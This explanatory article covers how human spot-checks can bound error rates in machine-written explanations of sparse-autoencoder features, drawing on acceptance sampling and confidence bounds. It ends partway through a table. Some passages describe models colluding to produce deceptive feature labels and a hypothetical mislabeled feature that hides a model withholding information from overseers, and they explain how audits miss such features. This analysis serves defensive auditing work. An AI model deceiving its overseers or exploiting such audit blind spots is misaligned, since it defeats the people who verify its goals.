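# Statistical guarantees from human spot-checks of automated interpretability output

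## What is a spot-check of machine-written explanations meant to show?

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what happens inside another. Each description is short, usually a phrase or a sentence, and covers one internal component of the model under study. Large models have so many of these components that nobody can read all the descriptions, let alone test them, but people can test a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Factories have long inspected light bulbs this way, and auditors have long checked invoices this way. The statistical methods developed for that work (acceptance sampling and audit sampling) apply to explanations with few changes. What a spot-check can show depends on how people pick the sample, how large it is, and which claim it has to support. The claim that safety researchers most want to make is harder to support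 than the one a sample most directly supports.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. Each position in the list is a neuron. A neuron seldom has one clear meaning, because it often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. Many researchers therefore assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a particular mixture of many neurons, and that a model has more of these directions than neurons.

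A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find the directions. Its first half, the encoder, turns the model's activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from the few entries that are not. Training penalises poor rebuilding and also penalises the use of many entries at once. If x is the original list of activations, the result is an approximation of the form

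x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

where each d is a fixed direction, each f(x) is the strength of that direction in x, and b is a constant. Each direction, together with its strength, is a feature. A feature is active on a token when its strength is above zero, and the full set of features is a dictionary.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. One feature in the largest dictionary responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. The dictionaries reconstructed the layer's activations only partly, accounting for at least 65% of the variance. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest dictionary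 were never active over a sample of ten million tokens. A dictionary is thus an approximation of what the model does, and some of its features may have no behaviour to explain.

### How a model writes and scores an explanation

Training a sparse autoencoder produces features identified only by number. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source pipeline to describe them in words. They first ran ten million tokens of a public text collection through the model under study and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then showed 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, to an explainer, the language model that writes the explanations. They used Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and instructed it to describe concisely what the excerpts had in common.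 Finally, they gave the explanation to an automated judge, a language model that had to predict from the explanation alone which of a new set of excerpts would activate the feature.

One feature was active in phrases such as "will return to", "a return of responsibility", "quickly circle back" and "forced to retreat". The explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often with a sense of return or reversal. The judge then received five other excerpts. The first was about needing to go back, the second contained the word "regression", the third was about game species being driven somewhere, the fourth named a baritone, and the fifth mentioned students entering. The judge answered 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, predicting that the feature was active in the first three and inactive in the other two. The explanation is scored by comparing such answers with the feature's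 recorded activity.

In their larger experiments, Paulo and colleagues scored each explanation on 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts. On the test just described, the median explanation scored 0.74, and the middle half scored between 0.63 and 0.85. Explanations assigned to features at random scored 0.51, about the same as guessing. The typical explanation is therefore informative but well short of a reliable guide to its feature. Deciding how low a score must be for an explanation to count as wrong requires a separate, stated test.

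Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing explanations for a million features would cost 200 dollars at the prices of the time, or 20 dollars per 100,000. Judging the explanations with the test above, using the same Llama model, came to 588 dollars per 100,000 features, nearly thirty times the cost of writing them.

### How many explanations there are

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for reviewing explanations by hand, reports that a single dictionary usually has between 16,384 and 262,144 features. It adds that earlier studies often inspected only about a hundred features manually. One model can also have many dictionaries, since researchers train a separate one for each layer and sometimes for several places within a layer. The first Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind (2024) released for two of its Gemma 2 models, contained more than 400 sparse autoencoders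 and over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap.

Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025. It has dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with widths from about 16,000 features to a million, the widest at four selected layers of each model. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), calls it the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory up to then. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, covers every layer of seven Qwen models. For the 27-billion-parameter model alone, 64 layers with some 80,000 features each make about 5.2 million features, and the team trained that set twice, at two levels of sparsity. Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers publish features and their explanations, offers a search over 50 million features and other directions. By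 2026 it also listed dictionaries for newer models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

Reading all of these explanations is impractical. The three experts in the study by Kim and colleagues took an average of 45 to 56 seconds to decide whether a feature's explanations were adequate. At 50 seconds per feature, one person working full-time would need about 36 years to get through the 5.2 million features of the one Qwen model.

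*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer kind of machine-written explanation, produced by training one model to turn an activation into text and a second to turn the text back into the activation. Each text describes one activation at one point in one document, whereas a feature's explanation is supposed to hold wherever the feature is active. These texts don't come in a list, so anyone who wanted to sample them would first have to choose a finite collection, such as everything the system wrote during a particular audit.

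### Why ask people at all

In the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, the same Llama model wrote the explanations and judged them. McDougall and colleagues likewise graded the features of Gemma Scope 2 with an automated system and no human raters. Kim and colleagues call this arrangement a self-referential loop. The loop is not completely closed, because the judge's predictions have to match recorded activity, so a judge cannot raise a score merely by approving of the wording. A good score shows that a language model can use the explanation to predict the feature's activity on the excerpts tested. It does not show that a person would understand the feature correctly from the same explanation, and some evidence on this is discouraging. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators read an explanation and then had to pick which of two similar texts activated the feature. With the explanations published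 on Neuronpedia, they were right for 31 of 50 features on average, where guessing would give 25. With explanations from the paper's own method they reached 43.67, so the task was feasible.

Automated scoring can also accept features that have no describable pattern. Kim and colleagues compared a rule based only on scores with their experts' judgments on 233 features for which they had prepared reference labels. Of the features labelled incoherent, the rule accepted 58% as well explained and correctly identified 10% as incoherent, while individual experts identified 67 to 87%. These figures should be discounted somewhat, because one co-author settled the reference labels after consulting a language model's rationales, the tool had steered the experts towards ambiguous features, and the acceptance threshold was lenient (0.35, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5). They still show that a pipeline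 can accept many meaningless features if no person checks its output.

One partial remedy is to keep any model from grading its own work. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a Qwen model and a Mistral model each write descriptions and test the other's. This addresses a model's preference for its own phrasing, but it does less to catch mistakes that both models make, which are a real possibility when models are trained on similar text. It also would not protect against models that cooperate, and Kim and colleagues cite findings that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive feature labels. The main reason to involve people is that their mistakes have different causes from the models' mistakes.

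### Population, sample and confidence

The population is the fixed, complete list of explanations that someone wants to make a claim about, such as the 16,384 explanations of one dictionary as they stood on a given day. The error rate is the share of these explanations that are wrong, which is unknown. To learn about it, people draw a random sample, in which every explanation on the list has the same chance of being picked.

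Most of the explanations that researchers have examined closely were not chosen at random. Templeton and colleagues chose the Golden Gate Bridge feature and three others because their meaning was straightforward, and warned readers that the four were not representative. The experts in the DECODE study looked at features that a tool recommended, and one expert suggested that it also show a random sample of the features it had labelled automatically. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examined the 100 features whose removal did the most damage to the model and 100 active features chosen at random. Only the results for the random 100 can be generalized to features that were not examined.

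Confidence is the term that most often misleads. Suppose that people draw 300 explanations at random from the 16,384, test them without error, and find none wrong. If 1% or more of the list were wrong (at least 164 explanations), a draw of 300 would contain no wrong ones less than one time in twenty. The checkers can therefore state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong. The 95% describes their procedure, which will pass a list that is worse than the stated limit at most 5% of the time. That 5% is the miss risk. The probability that this particular list is good also depends on what one had reason to believe about the explainer beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

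### Few errors, or none that matter

The clean sample of 300 supports a rate claim, that few of these explanations are wrong. It does not establish the existence claim that not one important explanation is wrong, because the sample is consistent with as many as 163 wrong explanations, which could be anywhere in the dictionary.

For much practical work, the rate claim is enough. *Qwen-Scope* describes a model that slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt. The researchers ranked the features active in the faulty answer, found one associated with Chinese, and suppressed it, and the mixing stopped. If they had misunderstood the feature, suppressing it would probably have failed and they would have looked further. Someone who uses explanations to find candidates for an experiment can tolerate a few bad ones, because the experiment exposes them.

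A person trying to verify a model's goals may never get the chance to catch a wrong explanation. One strategy is to go through every feature and check whether it is safe. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* traces this strategy to earlier writing on interpretability and argues that it depends on a strong hypothesis about features that is probably untrue. McDougall and colleagues list detecting deceptive planning and hidden goals among the open problems that their dictionaries might help with, but they also note that sparse autoencoders miss some features entirely. Even with a complete dictionary, the conclusion that nothing in the model serves a hidden aim would be a claim about every feature, so a single exception would make it false. Suppose a feature is active when the model withholds something from its overseers, but the explainer has described it as polite phrases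 in business letters. An auditor who searches the explanations for deception will never open that feature, and the audit will reach the wrong answer even if the other five million explanations are correct.

The auditor also needs more from each explanation than the right topic. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet connected with lying, deception and power-seeking, but cautioned against reading much into their existence, since a model may know about lies without telling any. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs an explanation that correctly describes what the feature does in the model, which is harder to get right and to check than its topic. The auditor can't easily reduce the work by looking only at important features, because the obvious way to find them is to read their explanations, and this misses important features whose explanations are wrong.

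## When is an explanation wrong, and how can a person tell?

Some explanations state which inputs activate a feature, and others state how the active feature affects the model's output. Most published explanations are about inputs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines their goal as approximating, in words a person can follow, the function that takes an input and returns the feature's activation. A person can then count errors by using the explanation to predict where the feature will be active on some inputs and comparing the predictions with the recorded activations. The explanation is wrong if the match falls below a stated level. Input checks give little evidence about claims that a feature affects the output, which need other tests, such as suppressing the feature and observing what changes.

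A low match can be due to the feature rather than the explainer. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that such scores make it hard to separate the quality of an explanation from the interpretability of the feature. If a feature responds to an incoherent mixture of texts, no short sentence will score well. This makes little difference to an error count, since the explanation misleads its reader either way. But it matters for reducing the error rate, because a better explainer cannot fix an incoherent feature.

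### Checking one explanation means sampling inputs

Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens through their models, or about 312,500 excerpts of 32 tokens. At five seconds per excerpt, one person would need about eleven working weeks to compare a single explanation with all of them. Reviewers therefore check an explanation against a sample of inputs, just as they check a dictionary by sampling its explanations.

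The usual shortcut is to show people the inputs that activate the feature most strongly and ask whether the explanation fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall, the share of activating inputs that fit the explanation. They illustrate the problem with six pictures (a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and an imagined neuron that activates only on the first three, the pets. In the table below, precision is the share of inputs fitting the explanation that also activate the neuron. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either or both.

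| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The explanation "animal" has perfect recall even though the neuron doesn't activate for half of the animals. Someone who looks only at activating pictures can't notice this, because they never see the bear, the monkey or the flamingo. Precision has the opposite weakness, since "dog" and "cat" score perfectly on it despite being too narrow.

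Looking only at a feature's strongest activations also hides what the feature does at moderate strength. An explainer that has seen only those examples may describe them well but miss the rest, and a checker who sees the same kind of examples will agree with the explanation.

### Metrics that fail simple tests

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether metrics detect explanations that are too narrow or too broad. They started with the labels of the concept that best matched each neuron. In the missing-labels test, they deleted a random half of the labels. In the extra-labels test, they added labels to random inputs until the concept covered twice as many inputs. Any useful metric should give a lower score after either change. To pass, a metric's score had to drop noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated ones.

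Five of 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score (which combines precision and recall), intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall did not drop for any neuron when the researchers added false labels, and precision dropped for only 46% of the real neurons when they removed true labels. Accuracy, the share of all inputs predicted correctly, did badly on both tests. The researchers regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable.

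Most of the failures occur because features are rarely active. If a feature is active on one input in 1,000 and an explanation covers all of those inputs plus an equal number of others, the explanation is wrong about one input in 1,000. Its accuracy is still 99.9%, but its intersection over union is 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfect explanation. Sparse autoencoders are designed to produce rarely active features, so this is the normal case for them.

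Even a good metric can fail if the inputs are poorly chosen. Correlation passed when the inputs were sampled uniformly at random, but failed the extra-labels test when half of them came from the strongest activations. OpenAI researchers had chosen inputs in this second way in 2023 to score explanations of neurons in language models. That same year, Huang, Geiger and colleagues found in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that OpenAI explanations with very high scores had relatively low F1-scores. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenAI's choice of inputs.

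A test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating excerpts, like the one Paulo and colleagues used, has a related weakness. Suppose a feature is active in one excerpt in 1,000, and its explanation fits all of those excerpts and 1% of the others. On 100 excerpts of each kind, the explanation will lead to about one mistake in 200, for a score of 99.5%. But in 100,000 excerpts of ordinary text, it will fit 100 excerpts in which the feature is active and 999 in which it is not, so about ten in eleven predictions that the feature is active will be wrong.

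In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), Tian, Tian and Hu had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a feature, and checked whether the feature was active on them. Many features that looked easy to interpret often stayed inactive, and the problem was worse in wider dictionaries. This kind of test exposes overly broad descriptions well but is much less effective at exposing overly narrow ones, because the new texts may leave out other kinds of text that activate the feature.

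### A crowd study of two hundred neurons

Measuring correlation with human judgments takes many more of them than a look at the top examples. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, worked out how to do it at a tolerable price. They studied neurons in two networks that classify photographs, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, and used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. If a is the neuron's activation on an image and c is 1 when the image shows the concept and 0 when it does not, the score is

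correlation = average over all images of (a − mean of a)·(c − mean of c) / (spread of a × spread of c)

where spread is the standard deviation. The score is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for none. Values of a come directly from the network, but people have to supply c, and labelling all 50,000 images for one explanation would cost about $600.

A uniform random sample would take less work to label, but it would seldom contain the concept. ImageNet has 50 validation images for each of its 1,000 classes, so a concept that matches one class appears in 0.1% of the images. A uniform sample of 180 would contain none of them about 84% of the time. In that case, c would be 0 for every image in the sample and the correlation would be undefined.

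The researchers used importance sampling instead, which draws informative images more often and corrects for this by weighting each drawn image by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the chance of drawing image x under uniform sampling and q(x) is its chance under the new scheme. An image that was 40 times as likely to be drawn therefore counts one-fortieth as much. The estimate varies least when q(x) is proportional to the size of the image's contribution to the correlation. That contribution depends on c, which people have not yet supplied, so the researchers used guesses from SigLIP, an inexpensive model that scores how well a picture matches a text. They drew images using the SigLIP-based scheme with 80% probability and uniformly with 20% probability.

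In a simplified case, SigLIP picks out 1,000 of the 50,000 images as candidates, all equally likely, and all 50 true examples are among them. A sample of 180 will contain about 145 candidates, of which about seven show the concept. Each candidate has a weight of about 1/40, so the estimated frequency is 7 × 1/40 ÷ 180, or about 0.1%, which matches the true frequency of 50 in 50,000. Images outside the candidate list have a weight of 5, the maximum possible. If SigLIP misses some examples, the uniform part of the scheme can still find them.

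How much this helps depends on how well the guiding model recognises the concept. For concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, guided samples of 180 images cut the average error in the correlation from 68% to 9%. Where SigLIP did little better than guessing, the error hardly changed (27.1% against 26.8%). Someone who adapts the method to language features should therefore expect it to help least with concepts that the guiding model recognises poorly.

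The other difficulty was that the raters made mistakes. They were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and in each task they saw 15 images and picked out those that contained the concept. The researchers estimated that a rater's answer for an image was wrong about 23% of the time. This is a serious problem for rare concepts, because if a single rater with that error rate labelled the whole collection for a concept found in one image in 1,000, only about one "yes" in 300 would be correct.

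The study therefore pooled several ratings with Bayes' rule, which combines them with a starting probability that the concept is present. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, and each "no" divides them by the same amount. If the starting probability is 5%, three "yes" answers raise it to 66%. Two "yes" answers and one "no" raise it only to 15%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. The calculation assumes that raters err equally often on every image, which is unlikely, but a version that let the error rate vary did slightly worse.

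Guided sampling cut the number of images needed about 13-fold, and pooling cut the ratings per image about threefold, which together reduced the cost about 40-fold. These figures, like the 23%, come from the version published at CVPR; earlier preprints give different ones. The main study tested five explanation methods on 100 random neurons in each network, for a total of 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs. With 180 images per pair and three raters per image, it took 540,000 judgments and cost $2,160. The researchers estimate that a conventional design would have cost about $90,000.

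The resulting scores are still rough. In a trial on ten neurons with known labels, this budget left an expected error of about 20% in the correlation when SigLIP's guesses supplied the starting probabilities, and about 25% without them. The raters in the main study agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. Three of the researchers agreed much more closely when they rated images from the ten-neuron trial, so better checkers are available but cost more.

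The explanations scored poorly, with the best method reaching an average correlation of only about 0.2. This may be partly because they described neurons (one in ResNet-50 was active on both trains and invertebrates), and features from a sparse autoencoder might do better. The scores also depended on the pooling. For the best method on ViT-B-16, the average was 0.10 with a flat 5% starting probability and 0.245 with SigLIP's guesses. That method had also used SigLIP to choose its explanations, which may have helped it. With the flat starting probability, its lead over the runner-up on that network could easily have been due to chance. The study's ranking of methods is therefore more trustworthy than its absolute scores, but an error count depends on the absolute scores.

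### Bounds for one neuron's explanation

The error figures in the crowd study come from trials. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive mathematical limits instead. Their setting is a method that compares a neuron with a fixed list of C candidate concepts on k random inputs and picks the best match. For accuracy, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's measured score lies within

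r = √( ln(2C/δ) / (2k) )

of its true score over the whole distribution of inputs. The chosen concept is then at most 2r worse than the best one on the list. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023. The number of candidates enters only through a logarithm, so long lists are cheap: for one fixed candidate, r would still be 0.014.

When a concept is rare, the guarantee is weaker for more informative metrics such as AUC. AUC is the chance that a random input with the concept activates the neuron more than a random input without it, and its margin of error also depends on how often the concept appears. For a concept present in 0.1% of inputs, the margin in the same example rises from 0.023 to 0.73, which rules out almost nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.023 would take about a thousand times as many inputs. For intersection over union, only inputs that show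 the concept or activate the neuron count towards the sample size. Accuracy has the tightest guarantee because most of the score comes from inputs where the concept is absent and the neuron is inactive, which is also why it failed the sanity checks.

The theorem assumes that the list of concepts is finite and that the inputs are independent random draws from the distribution of interest. Explainers that write free text do not choose from a short list. The simplest remedy is to test each finished explanation on inputs the explainer has not seen, as Oikarinen and colleagues also advise, which leaves only one candidate to assess. The limits account only for sampling error, so errors in the concept labels are additional. Each limit also applies to only one neuron, so with δ = 0.05 for each of 16,384 features, as many as 819 of the guarantees could be expected to fail.

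Yan and colleagues also address stability, or whether a different set of inputs would have led to the same concept. They repeat the search on resampled inputs and report a set of possible concepts, built to contain the true one with a stated probability. If the set contains several unrelated concepts, a human checker would have reason to suspect that the single published explanation depends partly on which inputs happened to be used.

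### Rare inputs and rare features

An explanation can be right on nearly everything a checker sees and wrong in the few cases that matter. Suppose that 1% of the excerpts that activate the feature described as polite phrases in business letters show the model withholding something from its overseers. A random sample of 100 activating excerpts will miss all of these cases 37% of the time. Even if one turns up, the explanation still fits the other 99 excerpts and passes any ordinary threshold. A larger sample makes the score more precise, but the explanation will still pass because the score is an average and the exceptions barely affect it.

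The errors a spot-check can find also depend on where the excerpts come from. If they come from public web text, no sample of them will show that the feature also responds to something that happens only when the model works as an agent with tools. How well an explanation matches a feature can differ between sources of inputs, so people who report an error rate should name the source they used.

Rarely active features pose a more basic problem, because there may be too little evidence to write or test an explanation at all. Paulo and colleagues used 140 activating excerpts to write and test each explanation. A sample of ten million tokens contains that many only if the feature is active in at least one in about 2,200 excerpts. Many features are active less often than that, including the roughly 65% of features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary that were never active in their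 sample. More text would provide enough excerpts for some of these features, but others may never be active.

People who run a spot-check have to decide beforehand what to do with untestable features. They can remove them from the population, but then the result applies only to the rest. They can count them all as wrong, which is cautious but may obscure errors that somebody could correct. Or they can report them separately. If 10% of a list is untestable and 2% of the rest is wrong, the error rate of the whole list is between 1.8% and 11.8%. Omitting the untestable 10% without saying so would be especially bad practice in a safety audit, because a behaviour that a model shows only in unusual circumstances would probably involve features that are seldom active on ordinary text.

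### Turning a score into a countable error

Counting errors requires a score threshold, and the error rate depends heavily on the threshold chosen. In the scores that Paulo and colleagues published, a quarter of the explanations count as wrong at a threshold of 0.63, half at 0.74, and three quarters at 0.85. An error rate published without its threshold therefore gives readers very little information, and people who choose the threshold after seeing the scores can obtain almost any rate they like.

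A workable rule for human checkers could have two parts, one for each of the mistakes in the pet example. The checker first reads 20 excerpts drawn at random from all those that activate the feature, even weakly, and counts how many the explanation fits. The checker then takes 20 excerpts that fit the explanation, found by a search that ignores the feature's activity, and counts from the record how many activate the feature. The explanation is wrong if either count is below 16. If both counts are exactly 16, recall and precision are both 0.8, the F1-score is 0.8, and the intersection over union is 0.67. The search has to cover more than the obvious examples, and if it favours some excerpts over others, the second count needs the p(x)/q(x) correction.

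The two limits need not be equal. A description that is too broad wastes an auditor's time on irrelevant features. One that is too narrow can keep the search from finding the feature at all, so an auditor looking for hidden behaviour should set the stricter limit on recall. The auditor could also name a kind of excerpt, such as one in which the model deceives its user, and count the explanation as wrong if even one excerpt of that kind activates the feature and the explanation does not mention it. This rule catches exceptions that would be lost in an average, provided the sample contains one.

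Testing an explanation on a small sample of inputs can also give the wrong verdict. Suppose an explanation passes if it leads to correct predictions on at least 14 of 20 excerpts, a threshold of 0.70. An explanation with a true accuracy of 0.74 should pass, but it will fail about a quarter of the time. One with a true accuracy of 0.60 will pass about as often. With 200 excerpts and the same threshold, these chances fall to about 9% and well under 1%, respectively. The verdicts are partly random even though the checker in this example reads every excerpt correctly, and this randomness affects a bound on the whole population of explanations in the same way as human error does.

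## What does a random sample prove about the explanations nobody checked?

Suppose for now that checkers correctly mark every explanation in the sample as right or wrong. Telephone engineers worked out in the 1920s what such a sample proves about the rest of a batch, and their method applies almost unchanged to a dictionary of explanations.

### Acceptance sampling

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories wanted to inspect only some of the pieces in a batch of equipment before deciding whether to accept it. Their *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) gave a method for single batches that kept the cost of inspection low. Their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) provided ready-made plans that Bell's factories already used. The Second World War spread the practice, and *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System*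 (1982) traces the American military's sampling standard back to this work.

A sampling plan consists of a sample size n and an acceptance number c. Inspectors draw n pieces at random and accept the batch if at most c of them are defective. Dodge and Romig suggested choosing the pieces by drawing numbered chips from a thoroughly mixed bowl. A computer's random number generator now replaces the chips. When the plan is applied to interpretability output, the batch is the population of explanations.

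Any plan can pass a bad batch or fail a good one. Dodge and Romig called the chance of passing a batch exactly at the tolerated limit the consumer's risk, which corresponds to the miss risk δ. The chance of failing a good batch is the producer's risk. The operating characteristic curve shows both risks because it gives the chance of passing at every possible error rate. The table below lists points on the curve for a plan with 299 checks and c = 0, alongside those for a larger plan with the same miss risk at an error rate of 1%.

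| True error rate | Chance of passing: 299 checks, none wrong | Chance of passing: 773 checks, at most 3 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 46% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

Someone who only wants protection against a bad dictionary has no reason to prefer the larger plan, at least at the 1% limit, but the person who made the dictionary does. With 299 checks, a dictionary with only one wrong explanation in 1,000 still fails about a quarter of the time. *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes a usual way of balancing these interests by fixing two points on the curve, one for a good batch and one for a bad batch, and solving for n and c.

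Dodge and Romig chose between sampling plans by the average number of pieces inspected in total. In one example, a batch of 1,000 pieces with 3% defective could have at most a 10% chance of passing. Inspecting 75 pieces and allowing no defects would meet this requirement, and so would inspecting 170 and allowing up to two. If the factory normally produced 0.45% defective pieces, 29% of batches would fail under the first plan and 4% under the second. Inspectors had to check every piece in a failed batch, so the first plan required an average of 340 inspections per batch and the second required 205.

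That remedy also protected the average quality of what left the factory. Inspectors removed every defect from failed batches, so very bad production led to more defects being removed, and average quality could not fall below a calculable limit. Nobody can remove every bad explanation from a dictionary of five million. A team whose dictionary fails would more likely write new explanations with a better explainer and draw a fresh sample. Of the two guarantees, therefore, only the one for a single batch carries over to explanations.

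Dodge and Romig intended sampling for cases where inspectors did not need to be sure of every piece. They thought it might be inappropriate if a property was vital and full inspection was feasible. An auditor looking for hidden aims in a model is checking for a vital property but cannot feasibly check every explanation.

### When the sample contains no wrong explanations

The formula for a clean sample takes only a few steps to derive. If a share p of the explanations is wrong, a random draw is right with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep the miss risk at or below δ, the checkers need

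(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − p).

For small p, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so n is about ln(1/δ)/p. A clean sample is less likely when the error rate is higher than p, so the same n is also large enough for any higher rate.

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is nearly 3. A clean sample of n therefore gives an upper bound of about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a certain complication can rule out only a risk above about 3%. The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 6.9 for 99.9%.

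The exact sample sizes, assuming that the checkers find nothing wrong, are:

| Error rate to rule out | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

Raising the confidence level adds relatively few checks, because n grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence makes the miss risk fifty times smaller and takes 2.3 times as many checks. Lowering the error limit increases n much faster, because n is proportional to 1/p, so a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many checks.

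A team with time for 2,995 checks can use them to set a lower limit on the error rate or to gain more confidence in a higher one. If all the explanations in the sample are right, the team can rule out an error rate of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence. It could instead keep the limit at 1%, and the chance of missing an error rate that high would be less than one in ten trillion. A figure that small has no practical meaning, since a mistake by the checkers or a fault in the sampling software would be far more likely. Once the confidence is around 99%, it is usually better to use extra checks to lower the limit.

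### When the sample contains some

Checkers of a real dictionary will usually find something wrong. The upper bound is then the error rate at which a result this good or better would have probability δ. If k of the n explanations are wrong, it is the p that solves

P(at most k wrong in n draws) = Σ C(n, i)·pⁱ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published this method in 1934. With k = 0 it reduces to the formula for a clean sample.

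For 300 checks at 95% confidence, the upper bound on the share of wrong explanations is 1.0% if none of those checked are wrong, 1.6% if one is, 2.1% if two are, and 2.6% if three are. With three wrong, the observed rate is 1%, so the bound is more than two and a half times as high. To bring the bound down to 1% with three wrong explanations in the sample, the team would need 773 checks. This matches the larger plan in the earlier table because acceptance plans and upper bounds use the same calculation.

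Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson bound exact because its true confidence is never below the stated level, though it is often somewhat above. The textbook formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96·√(rate × (1 − rate)/n), has no such guarantee and works badly for rare errors. If the checkers find no errors, it gives 0% plus or minus 0%, whether they checked three explanations or 3,000.

People who want only an upper bound can also misread software output, because many programs print a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% risk at each end. For three wrong explanations in a sample of 300, the upper end of that interval is 2.9%, which is the upper bound at 97.5% confidence. Using it as a 95% bound is safe but makes the dictionary look slightly worse than necessary.

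### Measuring the error rate takes more checks

Ruling out a high error rate is easier than measuring the rate to within a small margin. Someone who wants to compare two explainers, for example, may need to know both rates to within a percentage point. The standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality. If the observed rate is p̂ and the allowed margin is ε, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²), so n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) is enough.

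At 95% confidence, a margin of five percentage points requires 738 checks. A margin of one point requires 18,445, which is more than the number of features in a 16,384-feature dictionary. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every error rate, including 50%, where the observed rate varies most from sample to sample, so it requires far more checks than necessary when errors are rare. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (Bardenet and Maillard, 2013) discusses Bernstein's inequality, which also takes the variance into account. If the team already knew that no more than 1% of the explanations were wrong, Bernstein's inequality would require only about 980 checks for a margin of one percentage point. But that margin is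 not much use when the rate itself is 1%. Narrowing it to a tenth of a point would take about 75,000 checks, whereas 2,995 checks that find no errors are enough to rule out a rate of 0.1%.

An upper bound on the error rate is therefore the better target when deciding whether a dictionary is good enough to use. A team that reports only an estimate with a margin has used some of its checking effort to learn about the lower end of the range, which the decision doesn't need.

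### The size of the dictionary hardly matters

The formulas so far treat each draw as independent, as if checkers put every explanation back on the list before the next draw. In practice nobody checks the same explanation twice. The exact calculation for a fixed list uses the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the chance of finding i wrong explanations as

C(m, i)·C(N − m, n − i) / C(N, n),

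where m is the number wrong in the population of N. To find the upper bound, a computer tries every possible m and keeps the largest for which a result this good or better still has a probability above δ. Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021), in *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*, provide a fast method for two-sided intervals of this kind, along with free software.

The correction for sampling from a finite list is tiny when the dictionary is large. If a random sample of 300 from 16,384 explanations contains no errors, the rounded claim that fewer than 1% are wrong allows up to 163 wrong ones. The hypergeometric calculation lowers this limit to 161. The next table shows, for lists of different lengths, how many explanations would have to be checked without finding an error to rule out an error rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence.

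| Explanations in the list | Checks needed | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
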